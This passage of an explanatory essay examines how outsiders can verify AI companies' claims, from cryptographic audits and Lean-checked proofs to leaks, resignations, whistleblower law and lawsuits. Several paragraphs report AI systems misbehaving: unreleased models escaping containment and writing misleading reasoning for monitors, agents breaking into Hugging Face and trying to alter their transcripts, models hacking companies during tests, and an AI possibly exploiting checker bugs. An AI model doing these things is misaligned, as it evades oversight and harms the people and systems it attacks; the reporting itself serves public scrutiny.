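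Such proofs take far more computing to produce than running the model does. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving the answers to 10,000 questions one after another would take about 100 days. Llama 3.1 405B is about 30 times larger than that model. Newer methods may be faster, but even a perfect proof would not show that the questions were absent from the training data, that the test measured anything useful, or that customers were using the same model.

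Secure hardware is a faster option that works at close to normal speed. Some chips contain a secret key and can sign a statement of which program and weights they have loaded. An outsider checks the signature with a public key from the chip's manufacturer, but has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the secret key. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract it with equipment costing less than $1,000. AI companies have physical access to many of the servers they use, so an outsider who suspects a company of cheating can't rely on this protection alone.

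Auditors could also check a company's account of how it trained a model. The company would save the weights at regular intervals and commit to each version with a hash. The auditor would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and compare the results. If the company had falsified a fraction f of the stretches and the auditor repeated k of them, the chance of catching at least one false stretch would be

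1 − (1 − f)^k

If a run were divided into 10,000 stretches and 5% of them were false, an auditor who reran 60 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. That would take 0.6% of the original computing, or about $21 million for a $3.5 billion run. Large groups of chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the auditor's results would differ slightly even from an honest company's, and the auditor would have to decide how much difference to allow.

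Verifying one training run would not reveal another run on chips the auditor didn't know about, so the auditor needs to account for all of the company's chips. At the highest level, Brundage and colleagues therefore combine cryptographic logs with surprise inspections, destructive testing of sample chips, and rewards for whistleblowers who report undeclared computing.

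## Results that can be checked without seeing the model

When a company publishes a mathematical proof, the proof contains all the evidence for the theorem. Anyone with the expertise can check each step without querying the model or inspecting the company's chips. If every step is valid, the theorem is true, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

Long proofs are slow to read, and sometimes only a handful of people can follow them, so mathematicians increasingly have computers check them.

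### What a check in Lean shows

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked, usually by computer, down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the proof consists of tiny steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects an argument with any gap, however persuasive it sounds.

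The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone translating this into Lean might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the translated statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because it can turn a hard theorem into an easy one whose proof Lean will rightly accept.

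On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

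The written argument can also differ from the formal one. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A valid Lean proof establishes the theorem it states, but it doesn't establish that a different written argument is correct.

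Lean itself has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. The remedy is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, since a false proof would then have to get past all of them. Aaronson noted on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. Three of those were papers from OpenAI's October release, withdrawn because of a sign error.

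In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Most people who believe such results are relying on authority, but they can choose an authority other than the company.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. A number near x has roughly a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime. Adding up these chances for every number to 10 billion predicts about 455,055,600 primes, and the true count is 455,052,511, so the prediction is off by about 3,100. In 1976 the mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

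error < √x × ln(x) / 8π

At 10 billion the limit is about 92,000. The proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 removes the condition from Schoenfeld's result, so the limit is guaranteed to hold even for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which mathematicians use to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by some number.

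The statement was the easy part to check, because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the Mathlib version. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two of the programs that then accepted the proof have been formally proven unable to accept a false one, assuming standard set theory is sound.

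Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, ran his own checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in the 17 million lines. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six checkers accepted this version too.

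Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. Rubinstein has been using three AI systems to help write a guide to the argument. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), several readers reported problems they had found in it with AI models within about eight hours of its release.

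### VP ≠ VNP

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released three days after Alpöge's, concern two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The permanent and the determinant of an n × n table both add up one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n, which would rule out a comparable shortcut.

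Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations is at least

2^(c (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c (log n)^(1/3))

where c is some positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so no fixed power of n is ever enough. It grows very slowly, however. If c were 1 and the logarithm were in base 2, the exponent would reach 3 only for a table with 134 million rows. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2ⁿ operations, which is vastly more than either bound, so the true cost is still unknown.

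The result does not settle P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that circuits restricted to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

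Both proofs come with Lean code. Anthropic's code has about 73,000 lines and accompanies a 70-page paper credited only to Claude (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). 张 noted that, as of 26 November, no mathematician had checked the whole argument by hand. That delays people's understanding of the proof, but Aaronson considers the Lean code a stricter test than normal journal refereeing. The two companies' arguments share some ideas but differ at key steps, so mathematicians have two approaches to study.

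### One success from a hundred attempts

A correct proof doesn't record how its author found it. Suppose one company gives its model a single open problem, and the model solves it. Another company gives its model 100 problems, gets one solution and publishes only that. Outsiders see one correct proof from each company and can't tell from the proofs how many problems each model attempted.

The difference matters to anyone with a new problem to solve. A model that solves 1% of such problems has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, so a single published success could come from a model that nearly always fails. If every attempt costs the same, the second company also paid 100 times as much for its solution.

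If a company publishes one proof and hides 99 failed attempts, it misleads people about the model, much as selective reporting of benchmark scores does, but the theorem is still true. Hiding failed experiments can mislead people about the result itself. If a company tested 100 useless drugs, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, about five would appear to work, and publishing only those five trials would persuade doctors that the drugs work.

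OpenAI's October release shows why the number of attempts matters. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI credited the results to an internal model. It said that most came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and that its models worked for an average of three hours on each result. These figures cover only the successes. According to Fortnow (2026) in *Open No More*, the papers contain solutions to 372 major open problems, and the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given. OpenAI must therefore have tried more than 3,720 problems. If the failures also averaged three hours each, the models worked for over 30 hours per problem solved.

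Solving even a few percent of major open problems is extraordinary, and Fortnow thought the release might represent more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades. But only OpenAI could have supplied the success rate. When companies don't give one, people rely on rumours. In September theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get an earlier set of ten solutions.

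Outsiders also rely on the company to tell them how much people helped. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. By his account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The 17 million lines would be just as valid if he had typed only one sentence, so checking them doesn't show how much he contributed.

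Companies sometimes volunteer unflattering details. In August 2026 Anthropic published a smaller result related to the Riemann hypothesis and said Claude had come across it after being asked to prove the hypothesis itself, which it failed to do.

Outsiders can learn a model's success rate if they choose the problems. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof, in which they posted ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI attempted all ten. It thought six of its answers were probably right, then conceded that one of those was wrong. Because everyone knew there were ten questions, OpenAI could not leave out the ones its model failed without people noticing.

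### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Everyone who enters the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, gets the same problems. In July 2025 there were six, each worth seven points. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its unreleased models had solved five and scored 35 out of 42, the cut-off for a gold medal.

The IMO's own graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions, and reported a score only where all three agreed. A researcher at Google DeepMind objected that the official marking guidelines were not public, and correctly noted that losing a single point would have turned gold into silver. But OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could look for errors the graders had missed. The choice of graders therefore mattered less than if the company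 had published only a score.

Official grading did not verify how either Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's model had worked. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisers "cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute used". They also could not validate whether people had been involved or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

The mathematician Terence Tao illustrated why such details matter by imagining changes to the students' contest. A team leader might let all six students work on a problem together, submit only the best solution, and quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Students who would not have won even a bronze medal under the usual rules might then win gold. A model that writes many solutions in parallel and picks one has a similar advantage. This is a legitimate way to use a computer, but the medal alone doesn't show how much computation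 the model used.

The medal was also a poor guide to what customers would get. The faster version of the model that Google released to subscribers in August performed at bronze level in Google's own tests.

### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs a website listing more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marked a problem as open when he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained solutions. Weil deleted his post.

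Outsiders corrected the claim within about a day because the solutions were public and Bloom knew how he had compiled his list. Lean could not have caught the error, because the proofs in those papers could all have been correct and the mistake was in saying that GPT-5 had found them first. To check that a result is new, someone has to search the literature, and finding nothing doesn't prove that the result is new.

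AI systems have since actually solved some of these problems. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean-checked solution to problem 728. Tao judged the solution to be more or less the AI's own work.

A Google DeepMind study published soon afterwards included figures that outsiders usually lack. Its researchers ran a Gemini-based system on 700 problems marked as open, and experts graded 200 of the proposed answers, finding 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the correct answers addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five solutions that seemed new. The researchers thought the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, not because they were especially hard. That explanation fits OpenAI's October release much less well, since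 many of its 372 problems were famous.

### Google's chip layouts

A published result is harder to check when part of the evidence is private. In June 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in *Nature* an AI system that arranges the large blocks of memory on a computer chip. It places one block at a time and learns by reinforcement learning to reduce

cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

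where λ and γ set how much crowded wiring and crowded components count. The researchers reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those that took engineers months. The comparison used parts of Google's own AI chips, whose designs are trade secrets.

A Google team led by Satrajit Chatterjee found that older methods did as well or better. Google declined to publish the team's paper, saying it did not meet the company's standards. Chatterjee sued after Google dismissed him in 2022.

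Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had welcomed the *Nature* paper in a commentary that he later retracted. In 2023 he and his colleagues rebuilt the parts of the system missing from Google's public code and tested it on designs that anyone could use. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, usually beat it. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps every improvement. It also accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

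e^(−Δ/T)

and gradually lowers T. If Δ is 1, the method accepts the change 61% of the time when T is 2 and less than 1% of the time when T is 0.2. This lets it escape from mediocre layouts early on and settle down later.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that Kahng's team had not run the method as published. They said the team had skipped the stage in which the system practises on other chips, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested the method on designs for older kinds of chip. Google said it had by then used the system in three generations of its AI chips. *Nature* investigated the original paper and closed the inquiry in September 2024 with an addendum and no retraction. In 2025, Kahng's group published an updated assessment that included the practice stage and newer chip technology, and the older methods still performed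 better.

Both sides could be reporting their results accurately. The system may do worse than simulated annealing on public designs and still do well on Google's chips, with Google's computing power and engineers. The working chips show that its layouts are usable, but not that they are better than what the best commercial software would have produced for the same blocks. To settle the dispute, someone independent would have to run the system and the commercial software on those blocks with equal computing resources, but Google has kept the designs private.

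### DeepMind's list of crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced in *Nature* that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. The company released the structures of the about 380,000 most likely to be stable, so chemists could examine them directly.

In this work, a crystal counts as stable if its atoms would not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known substances. For example, suppose the known compounds of elements A and B are A₂B and AB₂, with energies of −0.30 and −0.20 electronvolts per atom. An equal mixture of these compounds has as many A atoms as B atoms and an average energy of −0.25. A proposed crystal AB at −0.27 would be stable, while one at −0.22 would tend to break down into the two compounds. Anyone with the published structure and standard software can repeat the energy calculation, but it does not show whether a chemist could make the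 crystal or would want to.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied a sample of the list and reported in April 2024 that they had found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries were slight variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals. This shows that some of the predictions were right, but those crystals are only about 0.2% of the list, and chemists probably made the easier ones first.

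A companion paper described a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that had tried to make 58 predicted compounds, chosen partly with DeepMind's data. The paper reported success with 41 of them in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists reanalysed the published X-ray measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They thought that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the calculations had assumed that each element kept to its own positions in the crystal, while the robots had probably made a known material in which the elements were mixed at random.

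## Employees, leaks and court records

Chemists could reanalyse the Berkeley laboratory's results because its researchers had published their measurements. When an AI company keeps its measurements private, outsiders sometimes learn about them from employees who talk or from lawsuits that force the company to hand over documents.

### How much more do insiders know?

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety research non-profit Redwood Research, estimated how useful insiders' information is. In *How useful is the information you get* (Buck and Anders), he guesses that a job at a frontier company, with all the private information that comes with it, would be as useful for making AI go well as knowing now what he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. The company employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

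That figure is for an unusually well-informed outsider, since Shlegeris often talks to employees of these companies and hears industry rumours. Someone who relies on newspapers knows less. He estimates that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway between that of an outsider like him and that of the company's chief executive. But companies keep some projects from most of their own staff, and an employee may know no more about a rival than Shlegeris does.

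He thinks the most valuable private information is about safety practice. Insiders know how a company trains a model's character and combines that training with reinforcement learning, and very little of this is public. They can also see how colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. Some employees he knows moderately changed their views of the risk after learning this, while others said it made little difference.

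Employees can also learn what new models can do before the public does. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. An early form of o1, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, ten months before the public saw o1. Shlegeris thinks competition has since shortened these delays, and notes that Anthropic published test results for Mythos about a month after its staff began using it. Insiders can misjudge their own products too. The public's reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who built it.

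He ranks algorithms last, partly because open-weight models are only months behind. But companies have kept some important results to themselves. One was that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Google DeepMind published this finding, named after its model Chinchilla, in 2022. According to Shlegeris, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew it and could have used it to predict how quickly AI would improve. DeepMind compared Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, with an older model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, training took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam, and Gopher scored 60%.

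Shlegeris is not very sure of his 2.5-month estimate and would like someone to run a proper survey. He also warns that if AI systems made research four times as fast, 2.5 months would bring as much progress as ten months do now. He expects competition to shrink the gap at first. But once one company is confident of its lead, it will have less reason to release its best models, and the rumours may stop, which would leave outsiders with the least information at the most important time.

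### Leaks about unreleased models

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

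More than two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, so the report is good evidence that employees are worried and disagree about what to release. Companies used strong unreleased models for the autumn's mathematical proofs, which is separate evidence that such models exist. But Mills gives no test records or measurements showing how much stronger the models are. To judge the claim about containment, a reader would need to know how many times staff tested each model, how often it got out, and which safeguards were on.

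Counting the sources may also overstate the independent evidence. Anthropic's staff discuss their models' abilities in a shared Slack channel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima. Several of the sources may therefore have been repeating one message.

The companies' replies did not contradict the main claim. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

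The Axios report does not refute Shlegeris's estimate, because he was writing earlier in the year, expected the gap to widen, and counts rumours as part of what outsiders know. Axios also narrowed the gap slightly by publishing the story.

Leaks are easier to judge when they include a number that can be compared with another. For example, Anthropic's later filings confirmed leaked figures for its revenue. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later reported that the team had received only 1% to 2%. OpenAI's computing records would show how much the team received.

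Leaks about how a company organises its staff are harder to settle, because the two sides may describe the same facts differently. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but by its own account, separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that this resembles the arrangement the newspaper described.

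### Safeguards missing from internal use

Outside researchers who work closely with company staff can also pick up information. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, of the think tank GovAI, co-wrote a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others about AI that speeds up its own development. Chan said at a briefing that companies run models internally that have not necessarily had much safety testing, sometimes without safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name any.

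The companies' own admissions are better evidence than Chan's general remark. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its technical report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic said that when its Claude models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions.

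These admissions are about tests, where companies can have a good reason to switch safeguards off, so they don't show how often staff use unprotected models for ordinary work. Even complete internal records might not show what happened in an incident. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to alter the transcripts of their reasoning, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable".

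### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported that his post reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*).

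Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on the first stage of training, so he was well placed to know how they build models and what his colleagues believe, though he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He published no internal documents, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), his complaint was that the companies' safety work is real but inadequate for the pressure they are under.

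He also predicted that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Working at Anthropic gave him more information to base that prediction on, but he had not observed the outcome, and colleagues with the same information may disagree.

Two team leaders at Anthropic soon gave much better support to Coxon's claim that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026) reports both replies in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

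Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell its shares. They wrote under their own names, and their statements could have hurt the company, so they probably meant what they said. The statements are therefore strong evidence of what senior staff believe, but weaker evidence that the 10% figure is accurate, because nobody has a good way to measure such a probability. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered reporters' requests for comment on the resignation.

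David Robinson, who left OpenAI about a month later, knew about a different part of the process. He had led the safety team's transparency work and the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Few people are likely to know more about how OpenAI produces these reports, which outsiders rely on.

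In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures were growing as its models became more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue in testing (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also told National Public Radio that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

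Outsiders already knew about the incident. Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, added in an essay the judgment that the failure came from the company's habits and not from bad luck. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. In the same week, it cancelled the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed its own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson and OpenAI could both cite that decision, since a test had caught the problem but only shortly before the launch.

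People who resign in protest are not a random sample of a company's staff, because the most worried employees are the most likely to leave and publish their reasons. Those who think the company is careful have little reason to write about it. Signed letters are a better guide to how common a view is. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. But their support for a policy is not evidence of what any of them had seen.

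### What keeps insiders quiet

Employees normally promise to keep their employer's secrets, and companies fire people for breaking that promise. In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on AI safety. OpenAI also parted ways with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). An outsider can't tell from a dismissal whether the employee had exposed a danger or given away a trade secret.

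Shares give employees another reason to stay quiet. At the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought before its stock market debut, a millionth of the company would be worth $2 million. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, so he had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised.

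Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. While these terms applied, former employees had a financial reason to stay silent, so their silence was poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

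### What whistleblower law covers

American law protects some disclosures, but the protection depends on who makes them, what they reveal and whom they tell.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company |
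| California's general labour law | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government, managers |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act (federal) | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress, managers |
| Dodd–Frank Act (federal) | People who report to the SEC | Suspected breaches of securities law | SEC |

SB 53 overrides any contract that would prevent a disclosure it protects. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send each person who files a report monthly updates on the company's response. But it does not protect public statements. Coxon worked on training, so he may not have counted as a responsible employee, and his warning was public. Robinson probably had a better claim to be one, but Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* was also a public statement, not a report to the attorney general.

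An employee who reports dangerous but legal conduct has no violation to point to under the other laws, and this gap matters a lot in AI. SB 53 fills part of it, but only in California and only for risks of mass death or enormous damage. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect people who report dangers from AI even when nobody has broken a law, but Congress has not passed it.

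The Sarbanes–Oxley Act has protected Anthropic's employees since the company listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI has not yet listed, so its employees must rely on other laws. If Anthropic told investors that a model was safe and an employee had records showing otherwise, the employee could report suspected fraud. The employee would have a weaker case if the company had said nothing about the model.

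### What lawsuits have revealed

Before the trial in an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. A company that hands over only the flattering documents risks punishment by the court, and a witness who lies can go to prison. Many of the documents are old messages written by people who did not expect outsiders to read them.

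This process has revealed much about how companies obtained their training data. In October 2024 a former OpenAI researcher alleged that the company had broken copyright law in training its models (Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Readers had to weigh his word against OpenAI's. By contrast, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors, a judge could use Anthropic's own records to describe what the company had done.

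According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. The company then copied at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis and two million from another. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. An internal planning document about the scanning, which became public in January 2026, contains the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

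Alsup ruled that training on the books was lawful but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The settlement cancelled a trial at which Anthropic's staff would have had to testify in public.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, messages showed that Meta's staff knew Library Genesis was a pirate collection, and that the company approved its use after employees raised the matter with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. One engineer wrote that downloading such files on a company laptop didn't feel right. Judge Vince Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. Experts in the case tried to make Meta's Llama models recite those books, but could not get more than about 50 words from any book.

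In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, accused the company of abandoning that purpose. In reply, OpenAI published early emails, including one from 2016 in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk "it's totally OK to not share the science". This showed outsiders that OpenAI's leaders had considered secrecy acceptable within weeks of founding the company. The case also revealed private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, worried that it would be wrong to turn the organisation into a business without Musk.

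Questioning under oath can also show how little a witness knows firsthand. In 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the company's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying, and the board briefly removed Altman as chief executive. When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, he said that most of the memo's screenshots had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people involved. If only the memo had leaked, readers would probably have assumed it described Sutskever's own observations.

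Court records have their own bias, because lawyers quote whatever helps their client. OpenAI complained that Musk's side had taken Brockman's notes out of context, and it published longer passages. Readers can compare the two versions, but judges often let companies keep trade secrets out of the public record, so the full context may stay hidden.

The evidence also comes late. The public learned how Anthropic obtained its first books about four years after it downloaded them, and read Brockman's notes more than eight years after he wrote them. By then the companies had replaced the models in question many times. A lawsuit also requires someone with a legal claim, and it exposes only records relevant to that claim. When authors sued Anthropic over copied books, the court examined how the company had obtained them but had no reason to examine what its unreleased models could do.

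## What the public believes, and how past company claims turned out

The public mostly learns about AI from the news, advertisements and using it. Few people read court filings or system cards. Surveys give some idea of how accurate the public's beliefs are.

### Recognising AI

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center gave 11,004 US adults a six-question quiz on everyday uses of AI. One question asked which of four email features used AI, and 51% correctly chose spam filtering. People did best on fitness trackers, which 68% recognised as using AI, and 30% got all six questions right.

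Two years later Gallup asked 3,975 adults whether they had used any of six common kinds of product in the past week, including navigation apps, weather apps and streaming services. All six contain some AI. Nearly everyone (99%) had used at least one, but 64% did not realise they had been using AI. This ignorance is fairly harmless, since people can use a weather forecast without knowing how the app produced it. Companies' claims are now mostly about chatbots and agents, which people usually know are AI.

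Surveys give different figures for how many people use chatbots. Pew found that 49% of US adults did, up from 33% two years earlier (TechSpot, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, 2026). But in a poll that Elon University ran in May, 65% said they had used a large language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson, *Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026). Elon asked about a single week, which should produce the lower figure, so the difference probably comes from the wording or from who answered. Some people may count reading the AI summaries at the top of search results as using a language model. In the Pew research, 60% said they read these summaries (Southern, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, 2026), so at least 11% of adults read AI answers without using a chatbot.

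In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Oracore's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that 75% judged AI at least as good as humans at research, and 44% said the same of customer service and support. Nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even where they thought it was capable.

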